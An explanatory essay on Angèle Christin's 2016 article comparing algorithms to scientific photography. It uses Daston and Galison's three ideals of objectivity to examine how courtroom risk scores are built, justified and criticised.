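# Angèle Christin's "From Daguerreotypes to Algorithms": machines, expertise and three forms of objectivity

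## The essay and the question it asks

*From Daguerreotypes to Algorithms* (2016) is a six-page essay by the sociologist Angèle Christin on the objectivity of machines and human experts. By the mid-2010s, courts, banks, hospitals and newspapers were using algorithms, here meaning computer procedures that turn data about a person or case into a score, ranking or prediction. Supporters said the output was more objective than the opinion of a judge, loan officer, doctor or editor, and critics disagreed. Christin asks what exactly people claim when they call a machine objective and contrast it with a human expert.

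Most of the debate at the time concerned the growing reach of algorithms under "Big Data", as firms and governments had begun to collect and analyse records on a very large scale. Christin argues for a longer historical view. Since the eighteenth century, scientists have had to decide how far to trust their instruments and how far to trust trained people. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison traced their changing answers in *Objectivity* (2007) and found three ideals: truth-to-nature, mechanical objectivity and trained judgment. Truth-to-nature means showing the perfect type behind varied specimens, as an exceptional observer picks it out. Mechanical objectivity means recording things by machine or fixed procedure, with as little human intervention as possible. Trained judgment means having experts interpret images and data with a skill that can be taught. Christin's thesis is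 that this distinction helps clarify present arguments about whether algorithms are objective and who answers for their results in expert fields. One consequence, left implicit in the abstract, is that two people who disagree over whether a score is "objective" may be holding it to different standards.

The title names the beginning and end of the history. A daguerreotype was an early kind of photograph, made by fixing the image from a camera directly onto a polished, silver-coated copper plate. Louis Daguerre's process became public at the Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1839, and scientific admirers greeted it as an artificial retina for physicists. Photography matters to the history of objectivity because nobody had to draw what the lens showed. In Daston and Galison's account, as summarised in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015), photographic techniques inspired the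 move to mechanical objectivity, in which scientists tried to capture nature with the irregularities that earlier illustrators had left out.

Christin published the essay on 28 March 2016 in *ACM SIGCAS Computers and Society*, volume 46, issue 1, pages 27 to 32. The publisher is the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society of computer scientists, so Christin was presenting a distinction from the history of science to readers who worked in computing. The same issue carried articles on women in computer science research, on technology companies that become financial companies, and on privacy and brain-computer interfaces, according to dblp's contents list, *SIGCAS Computers and Society, Volume 46*.

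At the time, Christin held postdoctoral posts at the Data & Society Research Institute in New York, the New School for Social Research and the Fondation Maison des sciences de l'homme in Paris, according to the contributor's page *Angèle Christin* at La Vie des idées. Christin's interest in experts and numbers came from two long pieces of fieldwork. As a master's student, Christin spent a year in a criminal court on the outskirts of Paris, studying how judges and prosecutors reached decisions and what part racial bias played, according to Stanford STS's *Faculty Spotlight*. For the doctoral thesis, Christin studied how web journalists in France and the United States dealt with figures on their readership. By August 2017, when Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017) reported on a comparison of the two fields, Christin was an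 assistant professor of communication at Stanford.

This account of the essay is based on its abstract, its reference list and Christin's other writing. The reference list has only eight entries. One is Daston and Galison's book. Four concern particular fields: Poon (2009) on consumer credit scores and the making of subprime mortgage finance, Reich (2012) on electronic medical records and physicians' relationship to medical knowledge, Espeland and Sauder (2007) on law school rankings, and Bennett Moses and Chan (2014) on big data in legal and police decisions. The other three treat data and algorithms in general: boyd and Crawford's *Critical Questions for Big Data* (2012) and two articles, by Ananny and by Ziewitz, from a single 2016 issue of *Science, Technology, & Human Values*. Lending, medicine, legal education and policing are very different kinds of work, but in each a score, a ranking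 or a record system has come to be used alongside professional judgment.

### How a courtroom risk score comes about

Risk-assessment tools, which use statistics to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date, best show what is at stake. Christin had written about them with two colleagues in a conference paper five months earlier. Christin, Rosenblat and boyd (2015), in *Data & Civil Rights*, counted the arrival of such actuarial methods, which predict by a fixed statistical rule rather than an expert's assessment of the case, among the most striking innovations in American criminal justice of the previous thirty years. The paper describes their use in bail and pretrial release, sentencing, probation and parole, and juvenile justice. The tools rely on a small number of variables, some from the defendant's criminal history and others socio-demographic, such as age.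 Before trial, the score can affect whether a defendant who has not been convicted is released or held in jail.

The Public Safety Assessment, which the Arnold Foundation (now Arnold Ventures) developed for that pretrial decision, shows how the builders of a statistical tool start from past cases. According to the Utah Courts' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, the researchers gathered nine datasets, seven from states and two from the federal court system. These held 1,515,051 cases, usually described as "over 1.5 million cases". The researchers kept only the 746,525, about half, in which the defendant was released at some point before trial. They had little choice, because a person in jail cannot miss a court date. The tool is therefore based on people whom earlier judges thought fit to release, and the records cannot show how the others would have behaved.

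The builders also have to decide what to predict. The Arnold team chose failure to appear in court, new criminal activity, and new violent criminal activity. Earlier pretrial tools had merged the first two into one score, although a defendant who forgets a hearing poses a different problem from one who commits a burglary. The team then had to choose variables from the 960 candidate risk factors in the datasets. The researchers ran a meta-analysis, which pools results from separate datasets, then tested the factors against the outcomes, singly and in combination, and kept nine. When one of the nine was present, the rates of missed court dates and of new crime were higher by 5 percent or more, and the rate of new violent crime nearly doubled.

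*About the Public Safety Assessment*, a page from APPR, which now supports courts in using the tool, groups the tool's nine factors under age, criminal history, current offense and past court appearance. People often say the tool uses only age and criminal history, which is accurate only if "criminal history" includes missed hearings and the current charge. That description does convey that the score leaves out employment, housing, family ties and drug use, though a judge may hear about all of them from other sources.

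Each factor carries a fixed number of points, which the developers have made public, and the scores are calculated arithmetically from these points. The last step is validation, in which the developers check the scores against cases they did not use to build the tool. APPR reports that researchers did this immediately, with more than 500,000 cases from other jurisdictions. A score is not in itself a recommendation to release or detain someone. Local officials draw up a table that links scores to conditions of release, and the judge makes the final decision.

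Many tools for young offenders were built by consensus rather than by statistical testing. Steinhart (2006) compares the two methods in *Juvenile Detention Risk Assessment*, a practical guide for the Annie E. Casey Foundation's programme to reduce the detention of children. To test a single factor statistically, such as a felony arrest in the last six months, researchers would follow one group of young people with that factor and another without it, and compare how many in each group were arrested again or missed court. Steinhart calls this exacting, time-consuming and costly. Of all the sites in the programme, only New York City had built its tool in a similar way. At the other sites, a working group from the juvenile court, the probation department, the police, the prosecutor's and public defender's offices and local agencies met over several months, looked at forms from other places, and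 agreed on the factors and the points for each.

A form from Santa Clara County, California, which Steinhart reproduces, shows the result. The probation officer scores the most serious current offence, adds points for the young person's record and for aggravating circumstances, and subtracts points for mitigating ones:

$$\text{risk score} = \text{offence} + \text{history} + \text{aggravation} - \text{mitigation}$$

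A total of 0 to 6 means release, 7 to 9 restricted release, and 10 or more detention. For example, a boy arrested for stealing a car gets 5 points. He gets 3 more because a court found against him on a felony within the last three years, and 1 more for a confirmed history of running away. He loses 1 because a parent can take charge of him at once. His total is 8, which means restricted release. Without the earlier felony it would be 5, and he would be released without restrictions.

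At the design stage, the working group has no local data on reoffending. It borrows its factors from a common set that researchers have tested elsewhere, and it tries out the draft form on a sample of past or present cases. Steinhart warns against "intuitive guesswork" in the guide's introduction but acknowledges a few pages later that the choice of factors rests on local experience, knowledge and "informed guesswork". The members set the points by discussion, considering how many children the form would send to detention. They use the trial run mainly to check those numbers, and may then adjust the form to suit their goals. A separate validation study, which a site may or may not carry out, is needed to find out whether the young people released go on to reoffend or miss court.

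Some of the points may have nothing to do with prediction. Steinhart allows that a working group may require detention for firearm possession even if no research has tied that offence to reoffending. On the Santa Clara form, firearm possession scores 10 points, which is the threshold for detention. The officer who fills in the form cannot tell from it whether those points reflect a research finding or a local policy.

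The Arnold tool has stronger evidence here because its factors were selected by testing them against hundreds of thousands of outcomes. Yet people chose the three outcomes and the datasets, and local officials decide what each score should lead to. Both methods leave some decisions to committees, though they differ in how much they leave.

### What advocates claimed for the tools

Advocates in 2015 and 2016 promised more consistent, more transparent and less biased decisions. The argument from consistency rests on earlier practice, when many state laws allowed officials to lock up a child before trial on grounds as wide as the child's own protection. Steinhart reports that staff had too often used that ground to hold healthy children with attentive families. A form that applies the same criteria to every child reduces discretion, the room a professional has to decide a case by personal judgment,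 but does not eliminate it. The Santa Clara form has a section for overrides, which are decisions that depart from the recommendation based on the score, and a supervisor must sign each one.

Transparency is the easiest of the claims to check. Anyone can look up the factors and points of the Public Safety Assessment, and APPR says that the prosecution, the defence and the accused should all receive the scores. Fresno County's *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* says the tool "can enhance the transparency and consistency of pretrial decisions". A judge's hunch has no such documentation. However, the argument covers only tools whose makers publish the formula, and a defendant can learn from a published formula how his score was calculated but not whether it is accurate.

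These sources offer less evidence on bias. Steinhart's guide lists a reduction in the disproportionate confinement of minority youth among the good outcomes at sites with consensus tools. Steinhart claims only a correlation, and the sites were also developing alternatives to detention, which could have produced some of the change. APPR says that the Public Safety Assessment predicts well across racial and ethnic groups. Bias became the central public dispute about such tools soon after Christin's essay came out. Eight weeks later, on 23 May 2016, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) charged in *Machine Bias* that risk software used across the country was biased against Black people.

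The tools continued to spread despite the quarrel. Petis's *Overview of Pretrial Laws* (2026) finds pretrial risk assessment in the bail laws of 24 states, including Hawaii. APPR reports hundreds of thousands of Public Safety Assessments a year, with statewide use in Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah. Supporters now attach a condition to their advice, as in the R Street Institute's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (October 2026), which urges legislators to require a validated tool at the earliest bail decision but never to let it be the sole basis for detention.

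Advocates also use the word "objective" itself, but in different senses. In Steinhart's guide, objectivity concerns what goes into the score. The decision should rest on "ascertainable facts", such as the offence or the number of earlier referrals, and not on the screener's opinion of the child. Anne Milgram, a former attorney general of New Jersey who led the Arnold Foundation's work on its tool, applied the word to the resulting score. As Galison reports in *Algorists Dream of Objectivity*, she wanted an "objective measure of risk" for judges to combine with their own judgment. A tool can meet the first standard and fail the second, because the number of earlier referrals is a matter of record but the points a committee assigns to it may still predict badly.

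## Truth-to-nature, mechanical objectivity and trained judgment

Advocates of risk scores, like other people, use "objective" in more than one sense. Daston and Galison (1992) argue in *The Image of Objectivity* that the modern word fuses several older ideas, so people now apply it to reliable results, correct procedure and emotional detachment. Their essay traces one of these ideas, mechanical objectivity, through the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Their 2007 book discusses it alongside truth-to-nature and trained judgment.

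Daston and Galison draw their evidence from scientific atlases, which are books of pictures of a science's standard objects, such as bones, clouds, crystals or X-rays of the skull. Students use them to learn what a normal liver looks like, and researchers compare their own specimens with the plates. Since real livers all differ, an atlas maker has to decide which one to show and whether to tidy it up. Many makers defended these decisions in their prefaces. Daston and Galison read the prefaces alongside the plates and look especially at what each maker condemned as subjective, because these complaints show what the makers thought objectivity was for.

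Atlases suit a long history of objectivity because they form a large and nearly continuous body of work across many disciplines from the eighteenth century to the present, as Galison notes in a chapter of *Objectivity in Science* (2015). They also limit what the history can show. In the same chapter, Galison says that he and Daston deliberately set aside what objectivity might mean in other fields, including politics and journalism, so applying the three ideals to courtrooms means arguing by analogy.

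### Truth-to-nature

Bernhard Siegfried Albinus, a professor of anatomy at Leiden, published an atlas of the human skeleton and muscles in 1747. To make the drawings accurate, he cleaned and reassembled a skeleton, propped it up, and checked the position of the hip bones, chest and collarbones against a very thin man who stood naked beside it. He then set up two grids, one about four feet from the skeleton and the other about forty. He placed his artist, Jan Wandelaar, where the two grids lined up, and Wandelaar copied the skeleton square by square.

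Yet the finished engravings do not show any actual person's skeleton. Albinus chose a well-proportioned male specimen of middling height but still found it imperfect, so "those things which were less perfect, were mended in the figure". He compared this to a painter leaving a blemish out of a handsome face. Albinus saw no conflict between measuring carefully and then changing the result, because he believed that the perfect skeleton was as real as any particular one. Goethe similarly held that a researcher studying plants or animals had to make many observations in series to find the type, since any single observation depended on the light, the weather and the observer's mood.

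An atlas maker of this kind considered it a mistake to copy an accident, such as a cracked rib, as if it belonged to the human skeleton in general. Colleagues would have blamed an uncorrected plate on incompetence. But few people could be trusted to make the correction. In *Scientific Forms of Sight*, Galison (2014) describes the right person as a sage or genius who could see past the specimen to the ideal behind it. Correcting the pictures removed all individual variation. According to *Algorists Dream of Objectivity*, the practice also caused problems as the number of scientists grew, because many people were correcting their images in different and sometimes contradictory ways.

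### Mechanical objectivity

From about the 1830s, atlas makers increasingly took pride in showing things without correcting them. They traced leaves with a pencil, or inked them and pressed them onto the page. They printed snowflakes without perfect six-sided symmetry. In the 1850s Otto Funke, a physiologist in Leipzig, made drawings of crystals from blood and other body fluids as they appeared under his microscope. He included the yellow he saw at the edges of the view, even though he knew the lens caused it.

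Goethe would have thought this absurd, as Galison remarks, because Funke was knowingly drawing something false. But Funke saw his duty as faithfully passing on what he saw. Mechanical objectivity treats any intervention as a fault, even a correct one. Daston and Galison attribute this severity to a change in what scientists feared. Earlier anatomists had watched their artists closely, but scientists of the later nineteenth century also began to watch themselves, worried that a favourite theory or a taste for beauty would influence the picture. They therefore trusted patient workers who refrained from intervening, and they admired machines, which had no theories and did not get tired.

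A machine is neither necessary nor sufficient for mechanical objectivity. Funke drew by hand. A century earlier, the English anatomist William Cheselden had his artists use a camera obscura, a dark chamber in which a lens projects an image for tracing, but he still intended to repair the defects of his skeletons. Daston and Galison also give photography a smaller role than summaries of their work sometimes do, since opposition to idealised types began well before photographs filled medical atlases. The camera became the emblem of mechanical objectivity because it seemed to remove the human hand, even though a good painting often looked more like its subject.

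Scientists gave up a lot by exercising this restraint. A medical student could learn more from an artist's coloured drawing of a dissection than from a blurred black-and-white photograph. Erwin Christeller, who published an atlas of healthy and diseased organs in 1927, admitted that drawings had many advantages but considered photographs far superior as proof. He left the torn edges of his tissue samples in the pictures to show the limits of the technique, though he did remove dust and crack lines.

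A deeper difficulty was that an atlas is supposed to show what is typical, and somebody has to judge what that is. The German radiologist Rudolf Grashey dealt with this in his X-ray atlases by printing a range of rare but healthy variations, so that doctors would not mistake them for disease. No single picture stood for the normal skull any more, and readers had to work out from many examples where the normal ended. Daston and Galison conclude that atlas makers who distrusted their own judgment had left the judging to their readers.

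### Trained judgment

Twentieth-century scientists increasingly defended trained judgment openly. In a 1941 atlas of electroencephalography (recordings of the brain's electrical activity), readers were told that they needed a "seeing eye", which came from complete familiarity with the material. Its authors recommended measurements wherever possible but thought nobody was competent without this eye. By the late 1940s doctors were learning to tell different kinds of seizure apart in the recordings, and early attempts to do so by frequency analysis, which measures the rhythms in a trace, were less successful. In astronomy, according to *Algorists Dream of Objectivity*, trained observers sorted stellar spectra, the patterns that appear when starlight is spread out by wavelength, more accurately and with more repeatable results than any procedure that merely followed rules.

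The 1992 essay does not yet treat trained judgment as a separate ideal. It presents the 1941 atlas as a late result of mechanical objectivity, because readers had to recognize the patterns themselves. Galison's later examples are clearer cases of trained judgment, because the expert changes the picture itself. The lunar cartographer V. A. Firsoff compared many photographs of the moon and drew a map that corrected for misleading shadows. Robert Howard and his colleagues, who mapped the sun's magnetic fields, said that the raw output of their instruments would be too distorted to use and that a certain "subjectivity" was necessary.

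These scientists thought it was a mistake to print everything the apparatus produced if the result hid what mattered. Gerhart Schwartz and Charles Golthamer, who published an X-ray atlas of the skull in the 1960s, warned that a picture that kept to natural appearances could leave a critical lesion invisible against its background. Readers were now meant to trust the expert, whose corrected image was neither the raw record nor the ideal type. A reader who doubted a correction would need the original image to check it.

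Trained judgment resembles Albinus's approach in that an experienced person alters the picture, but the skill can be taught. A doctor can take a course in reading brain-wave recordings, whereas Goethe's kind of insight can't be taught that way. People who learn the skill can also compare their readings, and the astronomers defended theirs partly on the grounds that they were repeatable. The aims differ too, since Albinus wanted to show the perfect skeleton, while Schwartz and Golthamer wanted to find the tumour in one patient's skull.

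### A retouched photograph

Suppose a microscopist photographs a blood crystal. The lens has left a yellow ring around the edge of the picture, and the crystal has a chipped corner. Daston and Galison do not discuss this exact case, but their examples suggest the following answers.

| Ideal | Yellow ring from the lens | Chipped corner of the crystal |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-to-nature | Remove it | Repair it |
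| Mechanical objectivity | Leave it | Leave it |
| Trained judgment | Remove it | Leave it |

Albinus would readily have removed the ring, since he was willing to correct even flaws in the object itself. An expert like Howard would remove the ring because the instrument produced it, but would keep the chip, which is part of this particular crystal.

Mechanical objectivity's answer most needs defending, because everyone agrees that the ring is false. The defence is that scientists can be wrong about what they "know". When Camillo Golgi and Santiago Ramón y Cajal shared the Nobel Prize in 1906, Golgi showed pictures of nerve tissue he described as prepared from nature but "semi-schematic". He had corrected them to fit his conviction that the brain was a single connected net, removing detail he thought irrelevant. Cajal, who held that the brain consisted of nearly independent cells, was so angry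 that he could hardly stay in his seat. Cajal was right about the cells, and a rule against all retouching would have prevented Golgi's changes.

Mechanical objectivity is strict but allows some compromise. Grashey added a few contours to his X-rays where the photographic emulsion had failed, and he marked every addition. Astronomers corrected for the "personal equation", how early or late each observer habitually pressed a button as a star crossed a wire. A microscopist could likewise measure the yellow ring on an empty slide and subtract the same amount from every photograph. A follower of mechanical objectivity might accept this because, although someone would have to choose the rule, no one would decide on corrections picture by picture.

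### Forms of objectivity, or alternatives to it

Christin's subtitle refers to "three forms of objectivity", but Daston and Galison use the word more narrowly. For them, objectivity in science is mechanical objectivity, which emerged in the nineteenth century. Truth-to-nature and trained judgment are different epistemic virtues, meaning qualities that people value in the pursuit of knowledge. The publisher accordingly describes their book *Objectivity* as a history of objectivity "and its rivals". Their 1992 essay does mention several forms of objectivity, but that set includes the mechanical kind, a metaphysical kind, which equates objectivity with truth, and an "aperspectival" kind, which means escaping any particular point of view. A photograph can't be objective in this last sense because it is always taken from a particular position.

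The choice of words affects what people can argue about a risk score. In Christin's terms, someone defending experienced judges can say that their trained judgment is objective too, and the dispute is then about which form of objectivity a court should want. In Daston and Galison's terms, the same person can concede that the score is more objective but deny that it is better, because accuracy or some other virtue may matter more in the case. Daston and Galison's terms are more useful in a courtroom, because showing that the score is "more objective" does not settle the argument by itself. Christin's terms are closer to ordinary speech, since few people would happily say that their own method is not objective.

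The philosopher Ian Hacking would drop the noun "objectivity". In his chapter in *Objectivity in Science*, he argues that objectivity is the proclaimed absence of some particular vice, rather than a virtue. Daston and Galison partly agree, since they hold that each kind of objectivity takes its meaning from the kind of subjectivity it opposes. When someone calls a decision objective, Hacking advises asking which failing they claim to have avoided. Steinhart would name the screener's personal opinion of the child.

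### Are the periods too neat?

The division into three successive periods, each with its own ideal, seems too tidy. In 1774, decades before mechanical objectivity, the Scottish anatomist William Hunter already insisted on showing the pregnant womb exactly as he saw it. In 1902 Johannes Sobotta pieced together photographs of two or three tissue samples to guide some of his drawings. He said the method gave the artist no room for subjective alterations, but the result was a composite that matched no single specimen.

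Daston and Galison reply that they describe when an ideal arose, and that older ones survived alongside it. Galison writes that mechanical objectivity "supplemented but did not eliminate" truth-to-nature, and Golgi was still idealising in 1906. Hunter is a harder case because he seems to come too early. They answer that he preferred portraits of individual bodies partly for their beauty, felt no alarm about his own judgment, and even injected fluid into a womb to restore its shape. This is convincing about Hunter, but if two similar pictures can express different ideals, the plates alone cannot date an ideal, and much depends on what their authors wrote about them. The dates are therefore best treated as approximate. That is enough for Christin's comparison, which requires only that people today can still appeal to all three ideals.

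### Structural objectivity

The three-part scheme also leaves out a kind of objectivity that Daston and Galison discuss elsewhere in their book. Structural objectivity is the ideal that only relations any thinker could grasp and communicate, whatever their senses are like, count as objective. Two people cannot compare their sensations of red, for example, but they can agree that orange lies between red and yellow. Bertrand Russell took the idea a long way in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), whose central claim, as Demopoulos and Friedman explain, is that our knowledge of the external world is purely structural. The omission is understandable, because a method based on atlases is poorly suited to studying an ideal whose proponents distrust images.

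In one respect, structural objectivity describes algorithms better than mechanical objectivity does. A scoring formula is a set of relations, with no picture to retouch. Any officer who enters the same facts on the Santa Clara form gets the same total, and anyone with the form can check the sum. But followers of structural objectivity looked for relations that hold for every thinker everywhere, whereas the link between a missed hearing and a later arrest comes from the records of particular courts and may be weaker in another county.

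Structural objectivity also doesn't explain why courts wanted the tools. Advocates worried about the discretion of judges and detention staff, a concern much closer to the nineteenth-century fear of intervention. Mechanical and structural objectivity differ most clearly when a company keeps its formula secret. A computer could still apply the formula identically to every defendant, with nobody intervening, which would satisfy mechanical objectivity. But the formula would not satisfy structural objectivity, because the defendant and the judge could not examine the relations that produced the score.

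## The comparison of algorithms with scientific photography

Christin's abstract compares present-day algorithms with earlier scientific instruments but does not set out the argument step by step. The numbered version below is a reconstruction that takes its history from Daston and Galison.

1. People call algorithms objective because algorithms remove human judgment from a decision.
2. Nineteenth-century scientists made the same claim for the camera.
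3. The camera did not get rid of judgment. Scientists still needed it to make pictures and to read them, and many sciences came to rely openly on trained judgment.
4. Algorithms also contain human choices, about which data to use, which variables to include and what to predict.
5. So the absence of a human at the moment of decision is not enough to give a machine authority over an expert.

The conclusion rules out only one reason for trusting a machine. There may be other reasons, such as a good record of predictions, and the conclusion doesn't imply that the expert is right.

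Premise 1 is easy to document. Anne Milgram of the Arnold Foundation complained that even well-meaning judges decide "subjectively", and compared them to baseball scouts who went by instinct. Scientists make similar claims about their own work. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes proposals for an AI "Arbiter" that would screen manuscripts or predict which findings other laboratories can reproduce, partly to remove reviewers' bias. The paper warns of an "illusion of objectivity", in which scientists believe that a tool has no standpoint, although it carries the standpoints of its developers and training data. Still, Milgram did not want to remove people altogether, and few other advocates do.

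Some of the choices in premise 4 are less conspicuous than the Arnold tool's examples but can still matter to individuals. In *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, Höltgen and Williamson (2024) trained models to predict people's income from US census data, using either 2017 alone or 2014 to 2017, and tested both versions on data from 2018. In the four largest states, the choice hardly affected overall accuracy, yet the two predictions differed by at least 10 percent for about a tenth of the people. The developer's choice of years could therefore decide which side of a cut-off a person near it falls on, and the accuracy figures would give no reason to prefer one version.

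### One missed court date

In an invented case, the police have arrested Daniel, who is 19, for shoplifting, and a judge must decide whether to release him before trial. He missed one court date last year. The county's tool, also invented, gives him 2 points for his age and 2 for the missed hearing, for a total of 4. Of every 100 released defendants with 4 points, 30 missed court. In its table, the county recommends detention at 4 points and release at 2.

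A judge who followed truth-to-nature would use the record to decide what kind of young man Daniel is. If she sees a steady person who had a bad year, she treats the missed date as a blemish, like the defects Albinus corrected in his skeleton, and releases him. She alone is responsible for the decision, but a mistake would be hard to find because her authority rests on an insight that other people lack. A second judge might see a different type in Daniel, and neither could show the other to be wrong.

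Under mechanical objectivity, the judge adds up the points and detains Daniel without considering why he missed the hearing. Anyone can check the sum, which is a strength, but responsibility for a bad result is spread across the clerk who entered the record, the developers who set the points, the officials who chose the threshold and the judge who signed the order. Each of them can truthfully say that they followed the procedure. Daniel's case alone can't show that the prediction was wrong, because a 30 percent risk is compatible with his either attending or missing court. To test the prediction, researchers would have to follow several hundred released defendants with 4 points and see whether about 30 percent of them missed court.

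A judge who relied on trained judgment would start from the score and ask why Daniel missed the hearing. Suppose the file shows that the court sent the notice to his old address and it came back. The missed hearing is then like the yellow ring in the microscopist's photograph, because the court's apparatus produced it. The judge discounts it, releases Daniel with a text-message reminder, and writes down her reason. If he had forgotten, the missed hearing would be like the chip in the crystal, and she would count it. She is responsible for overriding the score, and a colleague or a higher court can check her reason against the file. Trainers could also give the same file to twenty judges and compare their decisions.

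Under all three ideals, if the judge mistakenly jails Daniel when he would have come to court, nobody will ever find out. Researchers can only estimate how often such mistakes happen from similar people whom judges released. The tool makes estimation easier by sorting defendants into groups that researchers can compare, whereas an unaided judge who records no reasons gives them little information.

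### Galison on sentencing and trade secrets

Galison makes a similar case in *Algorists Dream of Objectivity*, an essay in the collection *Possible Minds* (2019). He uses "algorist" to mean someone who deeply distrusts human judgment and thinks it violates objectivity. He replies that the sciences tried hands-off procedure and learned that it was one of several virtues that can conflict. For example, if engineers make an instrument as sensitive as possible, its readings may fluctuate too wildly for anyone to repeat a measurement.

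In a courtroom, objectivity can conflict with openness. Galison imagines two people convicted of the same crime, one of whom gets twice as long a prison sentence because of a formula that its owner keeps secret. He draws on the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, who has studied how trade secrets make it harder for defendants to mount a fair defence. He compares this with a film that Kodak and Ilford perfected just after the Second World War, which could reveal the interactions and decays of elementary particles. Physicists were delighted until the companies told them that its composition was a trade secret. Without knowing the composition, they could never be completely confident that they understood the processes they were studying.

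This is a different objection from the one in the numbered argument. Publishing the formula, as the makers of the Public Safety Assessment have done, would answer it, but the choices in premise 4 would remain. The film story is also less damning than Galison suggests, because the film worked. Galison does not reject algorithms outright. He writes that mechanical objectivity requires a sacrifice, which is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes would be devastating for a just society.

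### Accuracy as a reason to trust the machine

Many defenders of algorithms would accept the conclusion but consider it irrelevant, because they trust the formula for its better predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviewed 136 studies that compared experts with formulas, in fields from medical diagnosis to parole. The formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the expert in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A "clear" difference was roughly that between being right 50 percent and 60 percent of the time.

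People often quote this result as 128 out of 136, which counts ties as wins for the formula. Grove and Meehl defend this because formulas usually cost less. But in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report of the analysis, Grove, Zald and colleagues write that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average and substantially better in only 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on how they did the analysis.

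Even so, experts cannot easily dismiss the evidence, because in most of the studies they had all the information used in the formula and more. Their training and experience made little difference. The eight studies that experts won had nothing obvious in common, so experts cannot safely use them to claim that they do better in a particular field. Grove and Meehl also object to professionals who say that they use both methods, because someone still has to decide how to combine the facts about a person. The same objection applies to the judge who starts from Daniel's score and then adjusts it.

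One reply is that the formulas were better at combining facts, but people had selected those facts and defined the outcomes to be predicted. In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, a 30-item scale correctly predicted 90 percent of remissions, while psychiatrists predicted 52 percent. But hospital staff decided at a meeting which patients had improved, many of the items were clinicians' own impressions, and the scale's designer set the weights by judgment. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess tested a tally of 21 factors on 3,000 Illinois parolees, and experts had decided which factors counted as favourable. The tally was much better than three prison psychiatrists at predicting who would fail on parole, but slightly worse at predicting who would succeed. Both studies support premise 4, and Grove and Meehl would hardly object, since their claim is about how to combine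 data once someone has collected it.

A judge must also decide how much risk justifies jailing someone whom no court has convicted, and the 30 percent figure does not settle that. But if she jails Daniel because she feels sure he will not return, she is making the same prediction as the tool, and the review gives her little reason to think she makes it better.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) defends algorithms further, arguing that a person can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without seeing how the algorithm works, provided it is reliable, meaning that its outputs are true most of the time. Evidence of reliability comes from "reliability indicators" outside the algorithm's inner workings, including formal methods, performance measures, the skills of the people who build and use it, and scrutiny by a research community. Scientists trust a microscope partly because its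 makers used the laws of optics and partly because trained colleagues can accept or reject an observation. By the same reasoning, physicists could have been justified in trusting the secret film.

Durán holds that accuracy alone does not justify believing an algorithm's output. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort people into criminals and non-criminals. Durán reports an accuracy of about 95 percent. When the researchers assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggested that the network had not simply memorised the faces. Durán still holds that Wu and Zhang were not justified in believing that someone was a criminal on the basis of facial features. Nobody had retouched the photographs case by case or overruled the network, so the example has the minimal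 human intervention that algorists want.

Durán's position therefore challenges Galison on secrecy but supports the conclusion of the numbered argument. On this view, people can trust an algorithm because of the work of those who specify, test and maintain it. But reliability does not give anyone a way to contest a particular result. A judge may have good reason to believe the county's scores in general, while Daniel's lawyer, without access to the inputs, cannot discover that a clerk entered another man's missed hearing as Daniel's.

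### Cameras and insurance tables

Photography may also be the wrong predecessor to compare algorithms with. *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (Ochigame, 2020) traces risk scores to insurance, which is why people call them "actuarial". Chicago sociologists proposed statistical methods for parole decisions in the 1920s and 1930s, though the methods spread nationally only from the 1980s. Credit bureaus widely adopted statistical scoring from the 1960s, when its sellers offered it as a replacement for reports on a borrower's "character" based on personal interviews.

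An insurance table is closer to a risk score than a photograph is. Both sort people into groups and use the group's past to predict what a member will do. Nobody can check the 30 percent by examining Daniel, the way a microscopist can check a photograph against the crystal. Premise 2 survives this objection, because it requires only that people made a similar claim for the camera. News editors, for instance, came to prize photographs as objective because a machine had made them, and people now describe the output of news algorithms in much the same way. But the objection shows that the comparison with photography does little to explain what is special about prediction.

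The history of insurance also supports the conclusion, in a different way. In 1881, American life insurance companies began setting different rates by race, to the disadvantage of Black customers, citing differences in average mortality. Julius C. Chappelle, a Black state representative in Massachusetts, proposed a ban in 1884. His opponents cited death statistics. Chappelle and his allies argued from African Americans' prospects and potential for achieving equality, and the bill passed. The legislators did not need to prove the tables inaccurate to reject this use of them. The industry had more success in the 1970s with "actuarial fairness", the idea that each person should pay for their own risk. According to Ochigame, the industry presented risk classification as apolitical, objective calculation, and by the early 1980s it had defeated efforts to pass a federal law against pricing insurance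 by sex.

The historian Theodore Porter, who wrote *Trust in Numbers* (1995), offers a reason why professionals accept such calculations. In an interview with Adam Florin of the magazine *Triple Canopy*, Porter says that accountants and public engineers often disliked inflexible rules but felt they had no choice, because sceptical outsiders criticised them. Left alone, they would have made adjustments and exceptions, as doctors could until recently. In this setting, a measurement counts as objective when any two experts would reach the same result.

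Porter's account makes premise 1 more precise. People want to remove judgment when they distrust whoever is judging. Nineteenth-century atlas makers distrusted themselves, while advocates of risk scores distrust judges. Showing that a formula contains human choices does nothing to relieve the distrust of judges, which may be well founded. Porter warns that welfare officials with wide discretion might favour people close to them, which is especially bad for applicants whom others see as different. A defendant in that position could reasonably prefer a rule fixed in advance, even a crude one. Porter nevertheless thinks professional discretion can temper the rules.

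### Models that learn from examples

Daniel's score is a case of mechanical objectivity, since it comes from fixed points and a sum. A machine-learning model trained on thousands of labelled X-rays to recognise tumours is harder to classify. Nobody wrote down the rule it uses. It resembles the student of brain-wave recordings, who acquired a "seeing eye" through long practice and might not be able to explain a particular reading. Once trained, though, the model can apply the same calculation to every patient without anyone intervening. Trained judgment therefore describes well how such a model is developed, even though a hospital might use it in a way that fits mechanical objectivity.

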